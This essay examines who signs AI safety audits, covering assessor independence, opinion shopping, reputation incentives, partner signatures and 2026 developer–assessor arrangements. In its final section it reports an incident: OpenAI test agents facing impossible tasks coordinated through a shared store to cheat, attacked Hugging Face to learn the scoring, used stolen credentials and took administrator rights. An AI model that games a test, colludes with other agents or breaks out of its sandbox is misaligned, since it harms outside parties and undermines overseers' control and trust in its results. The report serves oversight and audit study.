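# Who Signs AI Safety Audits: Independence and Concentration Among Third-Party Assessors

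## What a signatory vouches for, and what independence means

A third-party assessment of an AI system is an examination by an organisation outside the company that developed it. The assessor may test a model for dangerous abilities, read the developer's internal safety documents, or check whether the company keeps to its own rules. The practice borrows from older fields, in which accountants sign opinions on company accounts, laboratories test consumer products, and penetration testers break into a client's computers to find weak points. AI assessments focus mainly on "frontier" systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

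Someone usually signs such an assessment when it is finished. Most people who act on the result never see the evidence, so they need to know what the signatory claims to have established and what ties it has to the company being assessed, but the terms used to describe both are imprecise.

### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a nerve agent. An outside organisation could sign at least five different statements about that claim.

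An evaluation produces a measurement. Brundage and colleagues use the term for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For example, an evaluator might ask a model four hundred chemistry questions, with its safety filters on and then off, and report how often the answers would have helped. The evaluator gathers the evidence itself, and the signatory vouches for the result only under the conditions tested, because cleverer prompting might produce a different answer.

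A review is an opinion on evidence that somebody else produced. The reviewer reads the developer's test results and safety argument, then judges whether the conclusion follows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways of doing this. Reviewers can re-run the developer's tests (which overlaps with evaluation), check whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that someone who studies only a test's design will miss errors that appear when the test runs, and that someone who studies only documents sees the safeguards as their designers intended them, which may not be how they work in practice.

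Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A frontier AI audit also requires deep access to non-public information. An auditor of the nerve-agent claim would ask whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether it ran them on the model that customers now use, whether managers followed their own release procedure, and whether staff are running an unfiltered version inside the company. The standards can be the company's own promises, a law or the industry's best practice. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, there were no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so two honest auditors could apply different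 ones.

An attestation is narrower. It is a signed statement that one specified claim is true or fair. Brundage and colleagues never define the word, and they use it for a company's own assurances about its training process, an auditor's confirmation that a published summary fairly reflects a confidential report, and cryptographic evidence of a chip's identity and settings. Readers should therefore check who is attesting and what that party examined. For example, an auditor who attests that the public summary of the nerve-agent report is fair bases that claim on a comparison of the summary with the report.

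A certification asserts that a product or organisation meets a published standard, for a set period or for as long as stated conditions hold. It should rest on an audit against that standard, and it gives the reader a yes or a no. Developers do hold some certifications. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, mention ISO and SOC 2, but these cover information security, not whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The obstacle to certifying a model's overall safety is scientific. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) judged the science too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. Certificates can also go out of date quickly because developers alter their models so often. Brundage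 and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop a grade automatically when the model or its safety settings change significantly.

The labels rest on a simpler distinction between producing facts and analysing them. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, thinks the two require different skills, doubts that one project should do both, and finds it odd that papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine them. He suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. If he is right, the signatories of some of the most important audits will be vouching for an inference whose premises come mostly from the company being audited.

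### Who answers for the report, and why readers look at the name

An audit involves four parties. The auditee is the company whose systems or practices are being assessed. The assessor examines them. The signatory, which may be an organisation or a named person within it, takes public responsibility for the conclusions. The relying party, such as an insurer setting a premium or a hospital buying the software, acts on the report without seeing the evidence behind it. A company's internal audit department falls outside this scheme. Gomez and colleagues see a use for one at AI developers, reporting directly to the board, but Brundage and colleagues consider such a department too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

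The assessor and the signatory are often the same organisation. They may differ when the work is too broad for one team, which is common when an assessment needs chemists, security specialists and experts in corporate governance. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole assessment's scope, conclusions and reporting. Each subcontractor can vouch only for its own part. For example, the laboratory that wrote the chemistry questions may have assumed that the filter stays on, while the security team may never have checked the filter. The lead auditor is responsible for noticing such gaps. In a consortium, where several organisations work jointly and none leads, readers should check whether anyone has that responsibility.

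A respectable lead auditor could abuse the arrangement by lending its name while a subcontractor with closer ties to the developer does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues admit this possibility and treat it as one more reason to make lead auditors sign their findings. They cite research that found such a requirement improved results in financial auditing.

AI developers commonly use a looser arrangement. A developer publishes a "system card", a document on the properties and risks of a new system, that cites test results from several outside organisations. Each organisation vouches only for its own test, so the developer alone vouches for the conclusion that the system is safe enough to release, however many reputable organisations the card cites.

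Readers would need signatures less if they could check the evidence themselves, but often they cannot, in many cases for decent reasons. Details of a model's construction are trade secrets, describing its security would help thieves, and developers already withhold parts of their thinking on chemical and biological weapons because attackers could learn from it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust. Even if a company published everything, readers would need an expert to interpret much of it.

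Buck's test for how much a reader has to take on trust is whether the conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. "The model answered 12 of 400 questions" passes because readers can reason from it, even though they cannot verify it. "On the basis of private information, we consider the risk low" does not pass. The missing facts may be the company's secrets or the assessor's own. Assessors keep test questions private so that developers cannot train a model on them, and in biology the answer key can be hazardous. In either case, readers cannot repeat the reasoning, but they can still examine the signatory's record, skill, and stake in the conclusion.

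### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a signatory vouches for also depends on how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The levels differ in how much time and access the auditor has, and above all in whether the auditor assumes that the company is telling the truth.

| Level | Time and access | Would catch | Would miss | Demands on the auditor |
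|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Any deliberate concealment; practice that departs from the documents | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some view of model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Faults outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, several sources of income, disclosed terms |
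| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring tools | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the auditee |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Probable government involvement |

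The authors estimate that AAL-1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million a year, all with very high uncertainty. They want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the few most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might become so in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon.

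A clean report at either of the lower levels therefore means that the auditor found no serious fault while assuming that the company was not deceiving it. Accountants call the resulting problem the expectations gap, because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when the auditor never undertook to do so. The scheme also requires the least independence at AAL-1, where the auditor relies most on the company's word. That is defensible because an AAL-1 finding claims little, but only if the level is stated wherever the audit is cited. A press release that calls a model "independently audited" can easily omit it.

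### Independence, and what it is not

Accountancy is a natural source for a definition of independence. The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants (including International Independence Standards)* (2024), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), divides the idea in two. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, is the state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the assessor had lost its integrity or objectivity.

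An assessor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. One who owns shares in the developer may still judge fairly, while one with no visible tie may be afraid of offending it. Since nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind, rules have to address ties instead. IESBA's test imagines a third party who need not be an accountant, but who has relevant knowledge and weighs every fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. Real outsiders in AI have much less information, which makes it hard for them to judge whether an assessor appears independent. Brundage and colleagues describe assessments done under individually negotiated and strictly confidential contracts, sometimes with even the assessor's identity undisclosed.

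People often use "independent" to cover four other qualities, and an assessor can have any of them without the rest.

Impartiality is freedom from bias, whatever its source. A campaign group that has never taken money from a developer is financially independent of it, but may still have already decided that the company is reckless. IESBA treats bias as a danger to objectivity, alongside conflicts of interest and undue influence. Its examples include confirmation bias, groupthink and automation bias, which is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system even when there is reason to doubt it. Automation bias is a risk in AI assessment because assessors often use one language model to grade the answers of another. AISI did so in its automated tests, and calibrated the grader against scores from human experts.

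Competence is a separate principle in the accountants' code, and in AI it is in tension with independence, because the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Access is what the developer lets the assessor see. An outsider with no conflicts of interest who can use only the public product may have little of value to report. Access deserves particular suspicion because it improves an assessment and the developer can withdraw it. Freedom to publish is the power to release an unwelcome finding without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information, and an insurer can't use a damning conclusion that is withheld.

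### Five threats

IESBA sorts the dangers to independence into five categories. All of them translate to AI without much strain.

Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the assessor's judgement. Equity is the most obvious example. Many experts in the field hold shares in frontier developers, and a former employee of a private company may find it difficult to sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the auditee and require everyone else on the assessment to disclose theirs. They would not exclude all shareholders, because that could leave too few people able to do the work. Dependence on fees is also a self-interest threat, as is the hope of a second contract, which a fixed fee for the first does not remove.

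Self-review arises when assessors must judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. An accountant might install a client's financial system and then report on how well it operates. An AI assessor does the same when it helps to design a safeguard, such as the chemistry filter, and later tests it. Assessors can easily drift into this. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of outside assessors: confirming a developer's evaluations, testing its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff, for instance by designing a bespoke assessment in a specialised field. An organisation that designs an assessment and later confirms its soundness is reviewing its own work. Milder cases are harder to judge, because any good assessor suggests improvements and it would be unreasonable to disqualify one for that.

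Advocacy means promoting a client's position to the point that objectivity suffers. IESBA's examples are an accountant promoting a client's shares or lobbying for legislation on its behalf. An AI assessor might praise a developer's model at its launch, or testify to a legislature for the developer's preferred bill. Assessors and developers are bound to agree on some policies in a small field, and that is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when the assessor speaks for the developer.

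Familiarity arises when a long or close relationship leaves the assessor too sympathetic to the developer, or too ready to accept what it says. Assessor staff who used to work at the developer now deal with friends there, and some may hope to go back. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues want for moves in both directions between developer and assessor. They concede that a long wait could exclude scarce experts, and suggest that recent employees could instead work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

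Intimidation covers pressure, real or perceived, that deters an assessor from acting objectively. Like an accountant, an AI assessor fears dismissal, but it also fears losing access to the next model, even if nobody at the developer makes a threat. Some assessors are more exposed than others. Buck writes that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. That is his account of his own organisation, but it is worth asking any assessor how much of its work would stop if the developer ended the relationship. IESBA also describes a subtler pressure, where an accountant agrees with a client because the client has more expertise on the matter. This is relevant to AI assessors because a developer nearly always knows more about its own model than an outsider does.

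A single tie can create several threats. Under the code, an assessor has three options: remove the tie, apply safeguards that reduce the threats to a level the informed third party would accept, or turn down the work.

### Four invented cases

The first example is a charity of fifteen people that tests models for the ability to act without human supervision. Foundations pay its salaries, it accepts no money from developers, and its staff hold no shares in them. This removes most of the self-interest threat. But the charity's research has value only if it can test each new model before release, and one developer supplies most of those models. The intimidation threat therefore remains, and might be stronger than at a commercial firm with thirty other clients. Refusing payment doesn't reduce that threat, but a contract that guaranteed the charity's access for several years, whatever it found,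 would help a good deal.

The second assessor is a taxpayer-funded government institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement, which the developer may end. AISI argued that third-party evaluations, including those by governments, will often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest. That is persuasive with regard to funding. The intimidation threat remains because the agreement is voluntary, though a state that can legislate is harder to bully than a charity. Politics can also create an indirect self-interest threat. If ministers have announced that the developer will build its largest data centre in their country, they have an interest in its good name, and the institute answers to them. If the institute has to join them in praising the developer, there is an advocacy threat too. A self-review threat can also arise when the institute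 recommends a fix to a safeguard and then tests the result.

A rival developer would bring more competence than either. It owes the auditee nothing, and it has models of its own, so it has no reason to fear losing access. It still has a self-interest, mostly in being severe, since a harsh report could send it customers. IESBA also counts access to confidential information that an accountant might use for personal gain as a self-interest threat, and an engineer who has spent a month inside a competitor's systems will remember what they saw. The rival could also be too lenient. If two companies assess each other, each knows that the other will report on it next, which is a form of intimidation, and both may prefer that regulators hear of no serious faults anywhere in the industry. A relying party would have to work out which way the rival was biased before it could interpret the signature.

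The last case is a firm that earns $400,000 for assessing a developer and $4 million a year from selling the same developer its monitoring software. The risk of intimidation is modest because the firm has offices and clients all over the world and could survive without this developer. Self-interest is plain, because a hostile report puts at risk a contract worth ten times the fee. If the assessment covers the developer's monitoring, the firm must also judge its own product, which is self-review. Brundage and colleagues call for strict boundaries between assurance and other services. The firm could respond by separating its two teams or by hiring another assessor to examine the monitoring. Hiring another assessor would deal with self-review, but neither step changes what the owners stand to lose. An informed third party who knew both figures would probably expect the firm to give up one of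 the contracts.

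## How the signatory's identity changes what a clean report is worth

After weighing an assessor's ties, a reader still has to decide how far to believe its clean report. The reader can calculate this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It requires three numbers: the probability of a serious fault before the report appeared (the "prior"), how often this signatory passes faulty systems, and how often it passes sound ones.

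P(fault | clean) = P(clean | fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(clean | fault) × P(fault) + P(clean | sound) × P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance of a fault given a clean report.

### One report, three signatories

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are assessed and 20% of them have a serious fault. A careful signatory passes 95% of the 800 sound systems (760) and 20% of the 200 faulty ones (40). Of its 800 clean reports, 40 are wrong, so a system with a clean report from this signatory has a 5% chance of a serious fault. The table repeats the calculation for two other signatories. All the figures are invented.

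| Signatory | Sound systems passed | Faulty systems passed | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 760 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 5% |
| Lenient | 760 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 15.6% |
| Passes everything | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 20% |

Even if the three reports are worded identically, the careful signatory's lowers the estimated risk by three quarters, the lenient one's lowers it by less than a quarter, and the third signatory's doesn't lower it at all.

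A signatory may pass 70% of faulty systems without being corrupt, perhaps because it could test only the public product or because its chemists were not very good. Competence and access affect this rate, as independence does. A clean report is no more useful to the reader when the signatory couldn't detect the fault than when it chose to ignore it.

Readers often don't know whether a careful or a lenient signatory wrote the report. If the two seem equally likely, the chance of a fault after a clean report is 10.6%, so not knowing the signatory's quality removes more than a third of the benefit of a careful review.

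### Who chose the signatory, and how many reports exist

So far the developer has had no say in who assessed it. Now suppose that every developer with a faulty system knows about the fault and hires the lenient signatory, while developers with sound systems split evenly between lenient and careful. The lenient signatory then passes 140 faulty systems and 380 sound ones, so a system with its clean report has a 27% chance of being faulty, which is higher than before the report came out. Real developers don't know all their own faults, so the effect would be weaker, but the choice of signatory is still evidence about whether the system is faulty.

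Opinion shopping makes a clean report less informative even when every signatory is careful and nobody lies. Suppose the developer privately commissions three careful reviews with independent errors and publishes any clean one. A faulty system fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the developer gets at least one clean report 48.8% of the time. A sound system almost always gets one. Out of 1,000 systems, about 98 faulty and 800 sound ones get a clean report, so a system with a clean report has a 10.9% chance of being faulty. With ten reviews, that chance would be about 18%, close to the 20% rate among all 1,000 systems, so a clean report would provide almost no information.

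Readers are worse off because they don't see the developer's other reports. If the developer published all three reviews and all were clean, the chance of a fault would fall to about 0.2%. If one were clean and two were adverse, the chance would be 93%. A reader who sees only the clean report can't tell which case applies, and so needs to know who selected the signatory and how many reports the developer commissioned.

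Neither fact is easy to find out in AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. They want standardised terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because the three reviewers in the example above have no ties to disclose.

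### The reputation argument

A well-known reason to expect signatories to be careful anyway is that their livelihood depends on their reputation. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, adopted new disclosure rules, its chairman, James Doty, said, "Auditing is a business about reputation." *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applied this idea to AI, suggesting that independent auditors with strong reputational and professional incentives to be truthful could help verify developers' claims. According to a post on the blog Data Leverage, edited in April 2026, published AI evaluations should be informative because the results affect the evaluator's reputation. The post makes the same claim about developers that test their own models, so by this reasoning reputation alone is no reason to prefer an outside assessor.

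The argument requires that faults come to light, that the signatory be blamed for them, and that the resulting loss exceed what the signatory earned by going easy. The first two probabilities multiply, so if either is low, the expected loss may be too small to deter leniency. Take an assessor that suspects a fault, would earn $400,000 for a clean report, and would lose $20 million of business if people blamed it for a disaster. If the fault has a 50% chance of surfacing, and blame then has a 50% chance of sticking, the expected loss is $5 million, far more than the assessor would earn. If each chance is 10%, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and leniency becomes profitable. If the disaster is also ten years off, an owner who discounts the future at 10% a year would value that loss at about $77,000.

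In accounting, restatements are a routine way for bad audits to come to light. A company issues one when it finds serious errors in its published accounts, and anyone can look up who audited the originals. But *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 786 days between the start of the misstated period and the announcement, and a quarter of cases took more than 1,156 days. If a fault in a frontier model took that long to surface, the model would usually no longer be at the frontier.

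AI has no equivalent of an accounting restatement, though some of its faults should surface much faster than accounting errors do. Thousands of people try to get round a popular chatbot's filters, so the public will soon learn if simple rephrasing works. Rare harms are harder to spot, because a model that could help someone make a nerve agent does no visible damage until somebody uses it that way. Until then, its record looks just like a safe model's. The public may never learn of faults inside the company, such as staff running an unfiltered version.

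Since 2017 American audit firms have had to disclose which partner led each listed company's audit. In *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson used these disclosures to test whether investors hold one client's errors against the same partner's other clients. Around the day a client announced a restatement, shares in the partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less, on average, than shares in other companies that the restatement affected, and the gap was wider for more severe restatements. (Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which wrote the disclosure rule.) This is decent evidence that blame can reach a named individual, even one who delegates most of the work.

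Those investors had a public admission that the accounts were wrong, and a database that linked it to a name. After an AI disaster, there might be neither. An attacker who used a model probably used textbooks too, and the developer may have changed the model's safety settings since the assessment. Narrow scoping is good practice, but it also makes a signatory hard to blame. The signatory can truthfully say that it never tested the new settings, and if five organisations contributed to a system card, each can say that the fault lay in somebody else's part.

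Arthur Andersen is the classic case of an auditor whose losses exceeded its fee. Its clients abandoned it after fraud came out at Enron, the energy company it audited. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks governments have since weakened the threat of such losses by choosing not to destroy large accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and went to a more compliant agency if one seemed likely to refuse the top grade. Scholl says the penalties came a decade or so later and never threatened any agency's survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost market share at once.

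In an opinion piece, Scholl opposes a proposal to rely on government-licensed private verifiers. He argues by analogy and gives no case of an AI assessor that went easy on a client. The analogy fits some assessors better than others. A charity of fifteen people has little to lose except its reputation, while a global firm that does AI assessments on the side could survive a scandal in that department. Readers want a strict assessor, but developers may not, and where developers choose the assessor, either kind could lose contracts by being known for strictness. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product, because they would not bear all the harm if it failed.

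*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argued that auditing can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failed audits have real consequences. It also called for strong incentives to report accurately and protection for auditors who raise concerns. It seems right not to rely on reputation alone. Reputation is a fair reason to trust a named signatory on a specific claim that outsiders can check once the model is released, but a poor reason to trust it on what happens inside the company.

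### Making the partner sign

If blame tends to get lost inside organisations, attaching it to a person is one remedy. British law has required the engagement partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, to sign the report by name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compares British companies before and after the change, and then with matched American and other European companies over the same periods.

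Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers use proxies. One is abnormal accruals, the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a company's circumstances don't explain. They can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. In the first year after the rule, abnormal accruals fell, companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold (meeting one is another possible sign of manipulation), and auditors more often issued qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Carcello and Li, quoted in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggest that greater accountability may lead partners and their teams to do more work.

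The PCAOB had suggested a similar requirement for the United States in 2009. Institutional investors supported it, while the big accounting firms objected that it would expose partners to lawsuits, raise costs, and make a team effort look like one person's. After six years of argument, the board settled for having firms name the partner on a separate form. American partners still sign in the firm's name, and the firm files the form on the regulator's website up to 35 days later.

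Cunningham and colleagues, who include the same Chan Li, studied the first year of this rule. They first compared companies before and after it took effect, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals fell, as in Britain, and so did the estimated risk of misstatement. Fees rose, and auditors seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. Because this comparison cannot separate the rule's effects from those of anything else that changed that year, they also measured whether the affected companies changed more than two groups the rule had not affected: companies that had already made their partners' names public through their annual meetings, and companies whose audit reports were signed in the seven months before the rule took effect.

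Most of the apparent improvement then disappeared. Eight of nine quality measures showed no statistically significant effect; the exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings more promptly. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first comparison group but not relative to the second. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably address the concern that their study was too small to detect an effect. For abnormal accruals, their 95% confidence interval against the first group ran from −0.019 to 0.014, while Carcello and Li's estimate for Britain was −0.041, so any effect of the American rule on accruals was probably much smaller. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reported higher quality in the first year of the American rule, along with higher fees and faster audits, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version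 of that study lacked a comparison group.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between Britain and the United States, but say that their data cannot separate them. Being named on a form may lack the psychological force of signing the report oneself. Or American partners may already have felt accountable, since they faced regulatory sanctions and a more litigious environment than British partners. Both explanations are plausible, but neither easily accounts for the Dutch result. Dutch partners did have to sign, in a legal and accounting environment similar to Britain's, yet *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in quality. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that British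 financial analysts were better informed after the signature rule, and attributed this partly to better audits. The British result therefore has some support, but it may not hold in other countries.

Naming auditors can also make them too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the American rule auditors issued more going-concern warnings, which express doubt that a company will survive, and that more of these were false alarms. Suppose the careful signatory in the earlier example began to fail 25% of sound systems instead of 5%. The chance that a system with a clean report was faulty would rise only from 5% to 6.3%, but the chance that a failed system was really faulty would drop from 80% to 44%, and regulators might stop heeding the signatory's failing reports.

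All of this evidence covers the first year or so, and names may become more useful as partners build up a record. The 2024 share-price study suggests this, as does work from Australia, which has required disclosure of the partner since the 1970s. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reported that researchers could use the Australian names to trace how much each partner relied on fees from a network of linked clients, which the firm's name alone would not have shown.

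Together, these studies give only modest support to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that lead auditors sign their findings. A personal signature is easy to add and might make some auditors more careful, but it helps readers mainly if they can look up how the signatory's earlier reports turned out. That record would take years to accumulate because there are only a handful of frontier developers to assess.

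### Do people trust an independent signature more?

To test directly whether a signature changes what people believe, researchers could show them the same AI safety report and vary only who signed it. A search found no published experiment of this kind. The available surveys ask instead what sort of assessor people want.

In a Gallup poll, 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, against 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, based on a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, found 89% in favour of compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Few people seem to object to independence in the abstract, but we can't tell from either result whether respondents could recognise it in a particular report.

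*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) interviewed people about labels for AI systems, and labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular kind. Interviewees still had sensible doubts about them. Nearly half worried that the judgements could be subjective. One said that the authorities could be "bribed", and another that companies might trick the system, as had happened with organic food labels.

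Other members of the public seem less wary. British participants in Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* wanted certificates to come from an independent and expert organisation, but most needed only to know that a product had a certificate to begin trusting it. They relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand and did not look closely at testing or governance. If most readers behave like this, they will trust a lenient signatory's certificate as much as a careful one's, and the careful signatory will get no reward for the faults it catches.

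## Who signs for the leading AI developers in 2026, and on what terms

By December 2026, two developers had published much of the information about who signed their safety audits and under what contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had named three outside assessors, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had named four.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biosecurity, and Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's other three assessors are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company's intentions, Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire makes software for studying what happens inside a model. A dash in the table means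 a search found no published answer.

| Developer and assessor | Who chose | Who pays | Access | Control over publication | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Anthropic | METR's donors; no fee | Six staff with roughly employee-level access; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR may contest in public | Free model access and usage |
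| Anthropic: SecureBio | Anthropic | — | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | — | Early stage; less than METR's | Fewer rights than METR | Accenture has a business group built around Claude |
| OpenAI: METR | OpenAI | METR's donors; no fee | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | — | Free model access and usage |
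| OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI | — | Six staff for four months; selected models and data, approved employees | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI | — | Six weeks; selected models, tests, documents and researchers | No public results on internal-only models | — |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | OpenAI | — | Internal models and training runs | Will publish some findings; main readers are OpenAI staff | Reported takeover interest from OpenAI |
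| Google and Meta: METR | — | METR's donors; no fee | Most capable internal models and some non-public facts, for one report | — | Free model access and usage |
| xAI: METR | — | METR's donors; no fee | Model access | — | Free usage |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others: UK and US government institutes | Voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | — | — | The British institute also works with METR |

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

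OpenAI let outsiders examine a serious failure of its own before either company published these terms. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) try to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

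According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the hack. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), names three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR.

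OpenAI limited the three investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore vouch for an account of what the agents did in one week of July, but not for whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators could not check this because it was also out of scope.

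METR had asked for more in principle. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators did interview nine researchers in some depth and received many records, though not all at once.

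OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to over-represent the attackers. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the team would have seen less than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it eventually reviewed. METR gives OpenAI credit for the extension, and this seems deserved, but the investigators needed OpenAI's permission to continue.

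The team tested how complete its transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. It had to take other points largely on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

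Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents overlooked a large amount of data when drafting one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summary described an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators say they could not be confident of noticing if the model had lied to them. Besides the familiar danger of automation bias, they were relying on a model built by OpenAI, the company they were auditing, and copies of that model had made up about 5% of the attackers.

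OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. In its opening statement, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is very useful to anyone relying on the report, because they can hold METR accountable if it failed to disclose an important omission.

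METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. In a footnote, they write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Even a charity with guaranteed funding faces this intimidation threat. The footnote suggests that readers should rely more on the report's facts than on its tone. It doesn't show that any finding is wrong. The report was unflattering to OpenAI, and an assessor that wanted to hide the pressure would have left the footnote out.

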